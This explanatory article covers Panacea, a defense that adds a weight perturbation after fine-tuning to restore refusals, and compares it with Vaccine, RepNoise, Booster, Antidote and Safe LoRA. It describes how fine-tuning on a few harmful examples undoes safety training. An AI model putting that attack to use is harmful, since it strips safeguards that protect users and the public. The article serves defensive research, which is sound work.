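# Panacea: restoring a language model's safety with a weight perturbation after harmful fine-tuning

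## Harmful fine-tuning and the defenses before Panacea

Panacea is a method for repairing a language model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests after training on a customer's data. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed it for companies that train models on their customers' behalf. During training, the company also computes a small change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and adds it when training ends. The change is meant to restore the refusals while keeping the model able to do the customer's task.

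A language model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text will answer a request for help with a crime much as it answers any other request. Developers therefore give it safety training, also called alignment, in which they show it harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it usually refuses such requests. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a particular task, such as sorting news articles or solving school mathematics problems.

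In fine-tuning-as-a-service, the customer uploads training examples, and the provider trains the model and hosts the customized version. The customer needs neither machine learning expertise nor expensive hardware, and can customize a proprietary model without having its weights. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI and Mistral as sellers of this service. OpenAI has since begun to close its self-serve version. Organizations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027.

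### How a few examples undo refusals

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained model on data that includes harmful answers, which weakens its refusals whether or not the customer intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service, for less than 20 cents. They then gave the model 330 prohibited requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The model complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including ones unlike its ten examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, changed in the same way. A hundred or fewer examples could reverse safety training that had used thousands or even millions.

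Qi and colleagues trace this to large models' ability to pick up a general pattern from a handful of demonstrations, which is usually a strength. They also saw refusals weaken, though less, after training on instruction data with no harmful content. They suggest that the model may forget part of its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may work against it. The effect of harmless data is less settled, since Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found in *Vaccine* that fine-tuning on harmless data from three tasks did little to break the safety training.

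An experiment from the following months shows more directly what changes in the model. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, trained a safety-trained Llama2-7B on purely harmful examples and, separately, on SST2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. As training went on they measured the harmful loss, the model's average prediction error on harmful answers:

$$h(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log P_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

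Here $w$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for a harmful request, $y_i$ for a harmful answer to it, and $P_w(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability the model assigns to that answer. A high harmful loss means the model is unlikely to produce such answers. Training on harmful examples cut the harmful loss sharply, even on examples outside the training data, while training on SST2 raised it slightly. RepNoise, Booster and Panacea all act directly on the harmful loss.

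### The threat model, the datasets and the metrics

Panacea uses the same threat model as the earlier work. A customer uploads a dataset in which a share $p$, the harmful ratio, consists of harmful requests with harmful answers. The remaining $1-p$ is ordinary data for the customer's task, such as math problems with solutions. The customer may have included the harmful examples on purpose or may not know about them. The provider trains and hosts the model and is responsible for its answers.

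The threat model also assumes that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the rest, so it cannot filter them out. Qi and colleagues provide some support for this assumption. They found that ten examples without explicitly toxic content could do much the same damage as openly harmful ones. But the Vaccine paper, whose defense helps less at high harmful ratios, argues that a provider's ordinary screening would catch such data more easily. The assumption is therefore most believable when $p$ is small. In the standard Panacea experiment, $p$ is 0.1, or one example in ten.

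Because the provider keeps the weights throughout, it can defend the model at three stages. In the alignment stage, it changes the safety training before any customer fine-tunes the model. In the fine-tuning stage, it changes the customer's training; a method called Lisa, for example, alternates between the customer's data and safety examples. In the post-fine-tuning stage, it repairs the finished model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the field along the same lines.

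The main argument for defending at the alignment stage is that the provider does the extra computation only once, as Huang and colleagues point out in *Booster*, whereas a defense in either later stage adds computation to every fine-tuning job. Nguyen and colleagues describe the drawback that such protection is static. The provider sets it before knowing how many steps the customer's training will take or how large they will be.

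The defender may have two datasets. The alignment dataset, used for safety training, pairs harmful requests with safe answers, while the harmful dataset pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. Researchers usually draw both from BeaverTails, a public collection of requests and answers with safety labels. Wang and colleagues took 5,000 pairs for the alignment dataset and 1,000 for the harmful dataset. In their standard setup, the harmful part of the customer's data also comes from BeaverTails, without overlap. This favors any defense that uses a harmful dataset, because the defender prepares with the same kind of data it later faces.

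The experiments use two metrics. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model judges harmful, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues compute it on 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails test set. Fine-tuning accuracy is performance on the customer's own task, for instance the percentage of correct solutions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Both are necessary, since a model that produced only gibberish would have a low harmful score. A provider also can't judge safety from accuracy alone, because Huang and colleagues found in *Vaccine* that accuracy hardly changed while models became more harmful.

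The undefended baseline, called SFT (supervised fine-tuning), is ordinary safety training followed by ordinary fine-tuning. To save computation, most of these experiments use LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.

### Defenses in the alignment stage

Vaccine, from February 2024, grew out of a comparison of a model's activations on the alignment dataset before and after fine-tuning. Activations are the intermediate vectors that each layer passes to the next. Fine-tuning had shifted them, and the shift was larger when the customer's data contained more harmful examples. Vaccine calls this shift harmful embedding drift and conjectures that it breaks the refusals, because the shifted activations may no longer encode the request correctly.

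Vaccine accustoms the model to such shifts during safety training. At every step the provider finds the perturbation of the activations that most raises the loss on the alignment dataset, then updates the weights so that the model gives safe answers in spite of it:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{w,\epsilon}(x_i),\, s_i\big)$$

In this formula $s_i$ is the safe answer to request $x_i$, $f_{w,\epsilon}$ is the model with a perturbation $\epsilon_l$ added to the activations of each layer $l$, and $\rho$ caps the total size of the perturbation. The inner maximum has a simple approximate solution. For small perturbations the loss changes almost linearly, and a linear function rises fastest along its gradient, so the worst perturbation points along the gradient and uses up the whole allowance:

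$$\epsilon_l^{*} = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|}$$

The numerator is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations $e_l$ of layer $l$, and the denominator is the length of the gradient over all layers. Finding the perturbation takes one forward and backward pass and updating the weights takes another, so safety training takes about twice as long (0.73 seconds per step for Llama2-7B, against 0.37). In the authors' own tests, the average harmful score fell from 53.2 to 46.4, but the advantage over the undefended baseline was only 3.4 points at $p = 0.2$, the highest ratio tested.

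Vaccine makes no use of harmful answers. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, thought they were essential. There was evidence that safety training suppresses a model's harmful knowledge without removing it, which would explain why fine-tuning brings it back so quickly. Their method, RepNoise, is an attempt at actual removal, by training on a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

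The stability term is the loss on harmless text and preserves the model's general ability. The ascent term is the harmful loss, which training increases because of the minus sign. The noise term measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise (random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution). If the activations were indistinguishable from noise, they would carry no information about the text, and later training would have little to rebuild harmful answers from. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the noise and ascent terms.

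Tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat suggest that the noise term provides most of the protection. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, the undefended model scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on a harmfulness classifier that runs from 0 to 1. A version with only the stability and ascent terms did no better, scoring between 0.70 and 0.77. With the noise term included, the score never exceeded 0.13. Rosati and colleagues were addressing a harder setting than fine-tuning-as-a-service, one where the developer publishes the weights and has no control over what others do with them.

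Booster, from September 2024, targets the speed at which a model takes up harmful answers. To the ordinary safety-training loss $f(w)$, computed on the alignment dataset, it adds a penalty on how much one simulated step of harmful training would lower the harmful loss:

$$\min_{w}\ f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right)$$

The second $h$ is the harmful loss after a step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers it fastest. The bracket is the size of the drop, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. For a short step, the drop is roughly $\alpha\|\nabla h(w)\|$, the step length times the steepness of the harmful loss. Booster in effect moves the weights to a region where the harmful loss is nearly flat, so harmful examples produce only small gradients. Nguyen and colleagues aim for flatness from the start and arrive at almost the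 same update, except that they adjust $\lambda$ at each step.

Each Booster step requires three forward and backward passes: one on the alignment dataset and two on the harmful dataset, one before the simulated step and one after it. An exact solution would also require second derivatives, which Huang and colleagues leave out because they take so much computation.

One concern is that Booster's penalty covers only one step from one starting point, while the standard Panacea setup takes about 2,000 steps (1,000 examples in batches of ten, with 20 passes over the data). Nothing in Booster's formula keeps the harmful loss flat at the weights those steps reach.

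### Repairs after fine-tuning

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, moved the defense to the other end of the process. They reasoned that if certain weights are responsible for harmful answers, then removing those weights should help no matter how the training produced them. After fine-tuning, the provider runs a harmful dataset $D$ through the model and gives every weight an importance score. The score, named Wanda, comes from research on shrinking models:

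$$S_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}|w_j|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

A weight $w_j$ scores high if it is large and if the input $X_j$ that reaches it on harmful data is strong. The provider then marks the highest-scoring weights with a 1 in a mask $m$, gives all others a 0, and deletes the marked weights in a single operation:

$$\tilde{w} = (1-m)\odot\hat{w}$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for entrywise multiplication, $\hat{w}$ for the fine-tuned weights and $\tilde{w}$ for the repaired weights. By default, the mask covers 20 percent of the weights, or 5 percent for GSM8K. The scores are computed on 2,000 harmful examples.

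The score involves no comparison with harmless data, which looks like a weakness. A weight that matters to everything the model writes will also rank high, and deleting it could hurt performance on the customer's task. In the paper's tests on SST2, pruning lowered accuracy by only about two points. The average harmful score fell from 73.5 to 60.9, so most of the harmful behavior remained after pruning.

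Safe LoRA needs no examples of any kind. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, exploit the fact that developers of open models often publish two versions, one from before the chat and safety training and one from after it. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives an alignment matrix for each layer:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

Fine-tuning with LoRA adds an update $\Delta W$ to a layer's weights. Safe LoRA projects this update onto the subspace that $V$ spans, which means keeping the part of the update that lies along directions in $V$ and discarding the remainder:

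$$\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W \leftarrow \hat{C}\,\Delta W$$

The provider makes this replacement only in layers where the projection changes the update's direction considerably, to preserve performance on the customer's task. A layer qualifies if the cosine similarity between its original and projected updates, which equals 1 when they point the same way, is below a threshold $\tau$. A good balance between safety and task performance required projecting about 11 percent of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

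It is unclear how much of $V$ concerns safety, because $V$ contains everything that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, including the ability to follow instructions. Also, when $V$ is a square matrix with an inverse, the exact formula makes $\hat{C}$ the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster version, $C = VV^{\top}/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the overall size of $V$. This version avoids the problem by scaling each direction by its strength in $V$. In their comparison, it did better than the exact formula on both safety and usefulness.

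What a provider must have on hand varies a good deal between the five methods:

| Defense | Stage | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Alignment | Alignment dataset | Control of the safety training |
| RepNoise | Alignment | Harmful dataset and harmless text | Weights before release or fine-tuning |
| Booster | Alignment | Alignment and harmful datasets | Control of the safety training |
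| Antidote | Post-fine-tuning | Harmful dataset | Fine-tuned weights |
| Safe LoRA | Post-fine-tuning | None | The LoRA update, plus aligned and unaligned weights |

Panacea requires a harmful dataset and control over the customer's fine-tuning, but a provider can use it on a model that someone else safety-trained.

### Erosion with more training steps

Wang and colleagues motivate Panacea by testing the alignment-stage approach. They prepared one model with ordinary safety training, one with Vaccine and one with RepNoise, then fine-tuned each on data with $p = 0.1$ and tracked its harmful loss and harmful score. The models started with different harmful losses, but in all three the loss fell and the harmful score rose during fine-tuning. Vaccine and RepNoise slowed the rise in harmful score compared with ordinary safety training, but did not stop it.

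Tiansheng Huang, the second author of *Panacea*, was the first author of *Vaccine*, so at least the finding on Vaccine doesn't come from a rival. The result also fits what Huang and colleagues had reported in *Antidote*. There, Vaccine and RepNoise weakened when the customer's training ran for more passes over the data or took larger steps, and so did two fine-tuning-stage defenses, Lisa and LDIFS (which penalizes changes in the model's activations). The provider runs the training, so it could in principle limit the number of passes and the step size, but some tasks need more passes or larger steps, and the customer is paying for accuracy.

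Wang and colleagues conclude from their test that defending a model before fine-tuning is probably not the best direction, and they turn to repairing it afterwards. Their test covered only two methods at a single harmful ratio and did not include Booster, which is thin support for a judgment on a whole class of defenses. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) confirm the erosion more broadly in *A Few Steps Further*. They tested six defenses, including Vaccine and Booster, on four models with public weights. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than it began, although one defense kept harmfulness low on one of the models.

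## How Panacea computes and applies its perturbation

Before designing Panacea, Wang and colleagues tried a much cruder repair. They took a model fine-tuned on partly harmful data and added Gaussian noise to its weights at intensities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The noise raised the harmful loss, and up to 0.05, more noise lowered the harmful score further. Fine-tuning accuracy also fell badly. At 0.1 the model broke down, with its accuracy dropping to 0.7 percent and its harmful score rising above 80.

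That last score is odd, because a model that can no longer do anything is unlikely to give useful help with a crime. Presumably the moderation model misclassified garbled text. If so, the harmful score means little once a model has broken down, whether it is very high or very low.

The experiment suggested that safer weights are not far from the fine-tuned ones. Random noise can move the model to them, but it disturbs everything the model has learned. Wang and colleagues reasoned that they could use a harmful dataset to choose the perturbation's direction, so that it would mainly affect harmful answers and preserve performance on the customer's task.

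### The objective

Panacea trains the weights and chooses the perturbation together:

$$\max_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \lambda\big(h(w+\epsilon)-h(w)\big)-g(w)$$

As before, $w$ stands for the weights and $h$ for the harmful loss. The term $g$ is the loss on the customer's data, including any harmful examples in it. The perturbation $\epsilon$ is a vector with one entry for each trained weight, and $\rho$ caps its length. The bracketed expression is how much the perturbation raises the harmful loss. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much that rise counts relative to performance on the customer's data.

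Nested problems like this one are common in machine learning, but usually one level minimizes what the other maximizes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) minimizes the loss under the worst nearby weight perturbation, to find weights whose whole neighborhood has low loss. Vaccine follows the same min-max pattern but perturbs activations. In Panacea both levels maximize, because the provider wants the perturbation to raise the loss, but only on harmful answers.

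The objective rewards only the increase in harmful loss from $w$ to $w+\epsilon$, so the model may well be harmful until the provider adds the perturbation. The objective also contains no safe answers. Raising the harmful loss makes the harmful answers in the defender's dataset less likely, but the formula does not determine what the model produces instead. Refusals can return only if the model retains some of what it learned in its earlier safety training.

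### Deriving the perturbation

For fixed weights, the inner problem is to find the vector of length at most $\rho$ that raises the harmful loss most. The solution rests on the same linear approximation as Vaccine's:

$$h(w+\epsilon)\approx h(w)+\epsilon\cdot\nabla h(w)$$

Only the last term depends on $\epsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, which gives

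$$\epsilon\cdot\nabla h(w)\ \le\ \|\epsilon\|\,\|\nabla h(w)\|\ \le\ \rho\,\|\nabla h(w)\|$$

The left side reaches this upper limit when $\epsilon$ points along the gradient and has the full length $\rho$:

$$\epsilon^{*}=\rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}$$

Dividing by the gradient's length keeps the perturbation at length $\rho$, whether the harmful loss is steep or nearly flat. A larger $\rho$ gives a larger predicted rise in the harmful loss, but it also moves the weights further from the point where the linear approximation holds.

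For example, suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient of its harmful loss is $(3, 4)$, of length 5, and $\rho = 1$. Then $\epsilon = (0.6, 0.8)$, which raises the harmful loss by about $0.6\times 3+0.8\times 4=5$. Increasing just the first weight by 1 would raise it by only about 3. A step of length 1 along $(0.8, -0.6)$, at right angles to the gradient, would leave it almost unchanged, and one directly opposite the gradient would lower it by about 5.

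With two weights, a random step often changes the harmful loss substantially, because it is rarely close to a right angle with the gradient. A random step has much less effect in the Llama2-7B experiments, where the perturbation covers about 25 million weights. The squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, so if it has $d$ entries, each has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The vector's component along any fixed direction, including the gradient, has the same typical size, which is $1/5000$ for 25 million weights. A random perturbation of length $\rho$ therefore changes the harmful loss by roughly $\rho\|\nabla h\|/5000$, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

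Random noise helped partly because it was so large. If the intensity is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, noise of 0.01 across 25 million weights has a total length of about 50, nearly all of it in directions unrelated to the gradient. The linear approximation fails over such a long step, and the curvature of the loss starts to matter. Fine-tuning has brought the weights close to a low point of the loss on the customer's data, including the harmful examples, and most long steps from there increase the loss. This would also explain the lost accuracy, because the loss on the customer's task rises for the same reason.

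### The algorithm step by step

The two levels of the objective depend on each other, so Panacea alternates between them. At each training step $t$, the provider does the following:

1. Draw a batch of the customer's data and a batch from the harmful dataset.
2. Compute the gradient of the customer's loss, $\nabla g(w_t)$, on the first batch.
3. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss, $\nabla h(w_t)$, on the second.
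4. Scale the harmful gradient to length $\rho$, which gives the perturbation $\epsilon_t$.
5. Add $\epsilon_t$ to the weights temporarily and compute the harmful gradient again on the same harmful batch, which gives $\nabla h(w_t+\epsilon_t)$.
6. Return to $w_t$ and update the weights with all three gradients:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\Big(\lambda\big(\nabla h(w_t+\epsilon_t)-\nabla h(w_t)\big)-\nabla g(w_t)\Big)$$

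The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Without the $\lambda$ term, the update would be ordinary fine-tuning. It treats $\epsilon_t$ as fixed, even though $\epsilon_t$ depends on the weights, so no second derivatives are needed. Each step takes three forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary fine-tuning, and the provider has to do this extra computation for every customer.

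After the last of $T$ steps, the provider adds the most recent perturbation permanently:

$$w_{\epsilon}=w_T+\epsilon_{T-1}$$

The final perturbation in the customer's model comes from a single batch of harmful examples. Perturbations from earlier steps affect the result only through the training updates. If harmful batches are the same size as the customer's batches, the final one contains ten of the 1,000 examples in the harmful dataset. A different batch would give a perturbation in a somewhat different direction. A provider could instead average the gradient over the whole harmful dataset, which would add about 100 passes to the roughly 6,000 in the training run.

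Wang and colleagues classify Panacea as a post-fine-tuning defense because it adds the perturbation to the weights after training, but most of the computation happens during the customer's fine-tuning run. A provider must therefore control the training to run Panacea as published, whereas Antidote and Safe LoRA can repair a finished model. However, Wang and colleagues point out that Panacea, unlike Safe LoRA, needs no prior knowledge of which weights or directions matter for safety.

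### Steepening the harmful loss where Booster flattens it

The formulas of Panacea and Booster look alike. Both compare the harmful loss at the current weights with the harmful loss a short step away. Putting the solution for $\epsilon$ back into Panacea's objective shows how much they differ. The perturbation raises the harmful loss by about $\rho\|\nabla h(w)\|$, so the outer problem is approximately

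$$\min_{w}\ g(w)-\lambda\rho\,\|\nabla h(w)\|$$

Booster's objective, under the same approximation, is

$$\min_{w}\ f(w)+\lambda\alpha\,\|\nabla h(w)\|$$

where $f$ is the safety-training loss and $\alpha$ the length of the simulated harmful step. The length of the harmful gradient appears in both, with opposite signs. Booster moves the weights to where the harmful loss is flat, and Panacea to where it is steep.

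This reading of Booster has support in the literature. Huang and colleagues note that their penalty resembles the one in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), which adds a multiple of the gradient's length to the training loss. That paper also tries a negative multiple, which gives the term the same sign as Panacea's. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which presents a later defense with a Booster-type term, likewise describes the term as moving the weights to where harmful updates make little progress. The claim that Panacea does the reverse is an inference from the two formulas, and measuring $\|\nabla h\|$ during a Panacea run would test it directly.

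In the two-weight model, Panacea and Booster move the weights in opposite directions. Let the harmful loss be $h(w)=\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ and the current weights $(3, 4)$, so that the gradient is also $(3, 4)$. Panacea's perturbation leads to $(3.6, 4.8)$, where the gradient is $(3.6, 4.8)$. Panacea adds a small multiple of the difference between the two gradients, $(0.6, 0.8)$, to the weights, which moves them outward to where the slope is steeper. Booster's simulated step leads to $(2.4, 3.2)$. The gradients again differ by $(0.6, 0.8)$, but Booster subtracts a multiple of this difference, which moves the weights toward the minimum at the origin. In this example, Panacea's perturbation raises the harmful loss by 5.5, from 12.5 to 18, with 5 coming from the slope and 0.5 from the curvature.

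The opposite signs make sense because the methods act at different times. Booster prepares the model for later harmful training, which a flatter surface slows down. Panacea prepares the model for its own last step, a perturbation that raises the harmful loss more on a steeper surface. If the gradient were $(6, 8)$, a perturbation of length 1 along it would raise the loss by about 10. But a steeper surface should also have a drawback during training, because harmful examples in the customer's data produce larger gradients, which could speed up the learning that Panacea later has to undo.

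### Tests of the mechanism

In their standard setup, which uses Llama2-7B and GSM8K, Wang and colleagues tested what the final addition contributes and how the result depends on $\lambda$:

| Version | $\lambda$ | Final perturbation | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | – | No | 45.8 |
| Panacea without the final addition | 0.001 | No | 44.3 |
| Panacea, weaker outer term | 0.0001 | Yes | 22.5 |
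| Panacea, default | 0.001 | Yes | 20.1 |
| Panacea, stronger outer term | 0.01 | Yes | 5.3 |

Without the final perturbation, the model is almost as harmful as one with no defense, as the objective suggests. Training on the harmful examples has made $w_T$ harmful, and the improvement comes only when the provider adds the perturbation. The result also somewhat eases the worry about steepness, since at the default $\lambda$ the extra term did not leave the unperturbed model more harmful than the baseline.

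The outer optimization is meant to make the final addition more effective, so this comparison cannot show whether the optimization is useful. The rows for $\lambda$ show that cutting it to a tenth of its default, which brings the training closer to ordinary fine-tuning, raises the harmful score by only 2.4 points. Most of the benefit at the default setting therefore seems to come from the perturbation itself. If so, a provider could get much of that benefit with less computation by fine-tuning as usual and computing one harmful gradient at the end. Like Antidote, this would require only the finished weights and a harmful dataset.

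Raising $\lambda$ tenfold has a much larger effect. The harmful score falls to 5.3, but fine-tuning accuracy drops by about half, from 16.7 at the default to 8.7. This fits the approximate objective, in which a large $\lambda$ trades performance on the customer's data for a steeper harmful loss. The 5.3 is not evidence of a better defense, since some of the decline in harmful score may come from a general loss of ability.

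Wang and colleagues also tried raising the harmful loss directly during fine-tuning, without a perturbation, but the harmful score fell only to 39.1 before the model broke. This is probably because the harmful loss has no upper limit. Training can always raise it further by making the words of harmful answers less probable, and most of those words are ordinary English that the model needs for everything else. RepNoise also failed when it raised the harmful loss without its noise term. Panacea instead moves the weights once, by a fixed distance, in a direction that raises the harmful loss.

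### Security Vectors, an earlier method with a removable part

An earlier method, Security Vectors, also trains a model in one state and deploys it in another. Zhou, Lu and colleagues proposed it in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023), and Wang and colleagues acknowledge its similarity to Panacea. The method relies on the fact that a model learns from its errors. If the model already predicts a harmful answer well, training on that answer produces a small gradient and changes the model little.

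Before any customer's training, the provider freezes the model and trains a separate LoRA module on harmful examples, until the model with the module attached gives harmful answers. It then refines the module so that it keeps this effect as the model's own weights change. During the customer's fine-tuning, the module $\theta_s$ is active but frozen, and only the model's own weights $\theta$ learn:

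$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(X;\theta,\theta_s),\,Y\big)$$

Here $X$ is a request from the customer's data and $Y$ is its answer. Because the module already accounts for the harmful answers, the harmful examples change $\theta$ little, while the examples for the customer's task still produce errors to learn from. The provider then switches the module off and deploys $\theta^{*}$ alone.

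Zhou and colleagues trained their module on 100 harmful examples and tested it on Llama2-7B-Chat. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 other harmful examples, an average of 55 percent of the model's answers to harmful requests received the worst of five grades from GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the module active during fine-tuning, none did. When they also mixed the 1,000 harmful examples with a new task, recalling facts about invented people in a fixed format, the model learned the task fully and still none of its answers received the worst grade.

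The protection weakened when the customer's training used a learning rate of 0.005, five times the rate Zhou and colleagues had used to train the module. Training a new module at the higher rate restored the protection. A provider would therefore need to know roughly what learning rate the customer's training will use, which is easier for a company that runs the training itself.

Both methods deploy weights that differ from those used during training by a vector tied to harmful behavior. Security Vectors subtracts a module that produces harmful answers, and Panacea adds a step that makes them less likely. The methods differ mainly in what the model learns during training. Security Vectors trains with its module active, which leaves the model little to learn from the harmful examples, so the weights that remain after the module is removed should not have learned the harmful behavior. Panacea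 lets the model learn from the harmful examples almost as usual, then counteracts the result with a vector computed from one batch. Zhou and colleagues also used the same module in nearly all their Security Vectors experiments, whereas Panacea computes a new perturbation for each customer's model.

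## What the authors' experiments found

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama2-7B, starting from the pretrained model and doing the safety training themselves. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples (700 for one of the four tasks) for 20 passes over the data. The default task was GSM8K. The defense, attack and test data all came from BeaverTails, whose makers also built the moderation model used to judge the answers.

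Twenty passes is a lot of training, and that choice affects the results. The undefended model stayed fairly safe early in the run, then became much more harmful in the last few hundred of roughly 2,000 steps. To track Panacea over the same run, Wang and colleagues added the current perturbation at intervals, measured the harmful score and subtracted the perturbation again. Panacea's score also rose during training but stayed stable over those last few hundred steps. Much of the gap therefore opened late, so a provider who trained for fewer passes would probably see a smaller benefit. Huang and colleagues showed in *Antidote* that long training also weakens the rival defenses.

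### Results at different harmful ratios

The main experiment varies the share of harmful examples in the customer's data from zero to one in five. These are the harmful scores:

| Method | Clean data | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 5.2 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 40.3 |
| Vaccine | 2.3 | 15.6 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 55.2 | 27.8 |
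| RepNoise | 2.7 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 54.0 | 30.8 |
| Booster | 4.6 | 21.0 | 42.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 | 39.6 |
| Panacea | 1.8 | 9.9 | 20.1 | 29.1 | 34.8 | 19.1 |

Panacea has the lowest score in every column. Booster hardly helps on average, and from $p = 0.15$ upward its models are more harmful than undefended ones. Antidote, the pruning method, comes closest to Panacea, with an average of 22.3. At $p = 0.2$ the two are nearly tied, with Panacea at 34.8 and Antidote at 35.3.

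In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report that Panacea reduces the average harmful score by up to 21.2 percent. That figure is in percentage points: the score fell from 40.3 to 19.1, which means about 53 percent fewer harmful answers. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gave 21.5 percent because its average also included $p = 0.25$, where Panacea scored 46.3 and the undefended model 69.4.

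A model repaired with Panacea is less safe than one that was never attacked. An undefended model trained on clean data has a harmful score of 5.2. With Panacea, the score is 20.1 at $p = 0.1$, which means the model gives a harmful answer to about one harmful request in five. At $p = 0.5$ the score is 65.5, or about two in three. A provider might well notice a dataset that is half harmful, so the result at 0.5 matters less in practice than those at 0.1 and 0.2.

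Panacea has little effect on accuracy. Averaged over the five ratios, it solves 16.2 percent of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 15.8 percent for the undefended model and 17.3 percent for Booster. Panacea's average accuracy ranks third in the final version of the paper, which adds Antidote to the comparison. Wang and colleagues still call it the second best, as it was in the first version.

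After fine-tuning on clean data, the model's accuracy is 15.0 percent with Panacea and 16.4 percent without it. Wang and colleagues say this happens because Panacea is designed to counteract harmful training, and here there is none. The lower accuracy matters because most customers presumably upload harmless data, and a provider that can't tell which datasets contain harmful examples has to apply the defense to all of them.

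### Other tasks and models

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment at $p = 0.1$ with three other tasks and two other models. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST2), classifying the topic of news articles (AGNEWS), and answering open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval). The models were Google's Gemma2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, both fine-tuned on GSM8K. The third column gives the lowest harmful score among Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster.

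| Setting | Harmful score, undefended | Best alignment-stage defense | Panacea | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 45.8 | 25.4 (Vaccine) | 20.1 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama2-7B, SST2 | 55.5 | 49.5 (Booster) | 32.2 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| Llama2-7B, AlpacaEval | 23.1 | 21.9 (Booster) | 18.7 | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| Llama2-7B, AGNEWS | 54.3 | 46.5 (Booster) | 44.5 | 83.5 | 81.1 |
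| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | 37.8 | 26.4 (Booster) | 10.7 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 12.5 | 9.0 (Vaccine) | 5.2 | 65.6 | 65.4 |

Panacea's benefit varies widely. It removes about 72 percent of the harmful answers on Gemma2-9B, but only 18 percent after fine-tuning on AGNEWS, which leaves a harmful score of 44.5. The length of the perturbation may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues report only one setting, $\rho = 1$, and a perturbation that suits GSM8K may be too short after training on news articles. Running AGNEWS with a larger $\rho$ would test this.

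Panacea barely changes the GSM8K accuracy of Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B, which each solve half or more of the problems. These results are better evidence of its effect on accuracy than Llama2-7B's, because Llama2-7B solves only about one problem in six and has little accuracy to lose.

Panacea's lead over Vaccine and RepNoise on the newer models may be partly due to how those two defenses were tuned. Wang and colleagues searched over several values to choose the rivals' settings, but they list only one chosen setting per method. On Gemma2-9B, Vaccine cut accuracy from 50.3 to 35.5 percent. On Qwen2-7B, RepNoise raised the harmful score from 12.5 to 33.6. Results this bad suggest that the settings suited Llama2-7B and transferred poorly.

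Wang and colleagues also applied Panacea to chat models already aligned by their developers. Providers are more likely to start from such a model than to do the safety training themselves.

Although Panacea's objective contains no safe answers, the model refuses in clear English in the examples Wang and colleagues print. Asked how to ruin the paint on a neighbor's car, it declines and recommends talking to the neighbor, while the models with the other defenses suggest paint stripper, a sandblaster or a power sander. Asked for pranks to play on other drivers, the Vaccine and RepNoise models first refuse, then describe some anyway. Three examples chosen by the authors can't show how often Panacea refuses properly, but they do show that the perturbation can bring back real refusals.

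### Harmful data from another source

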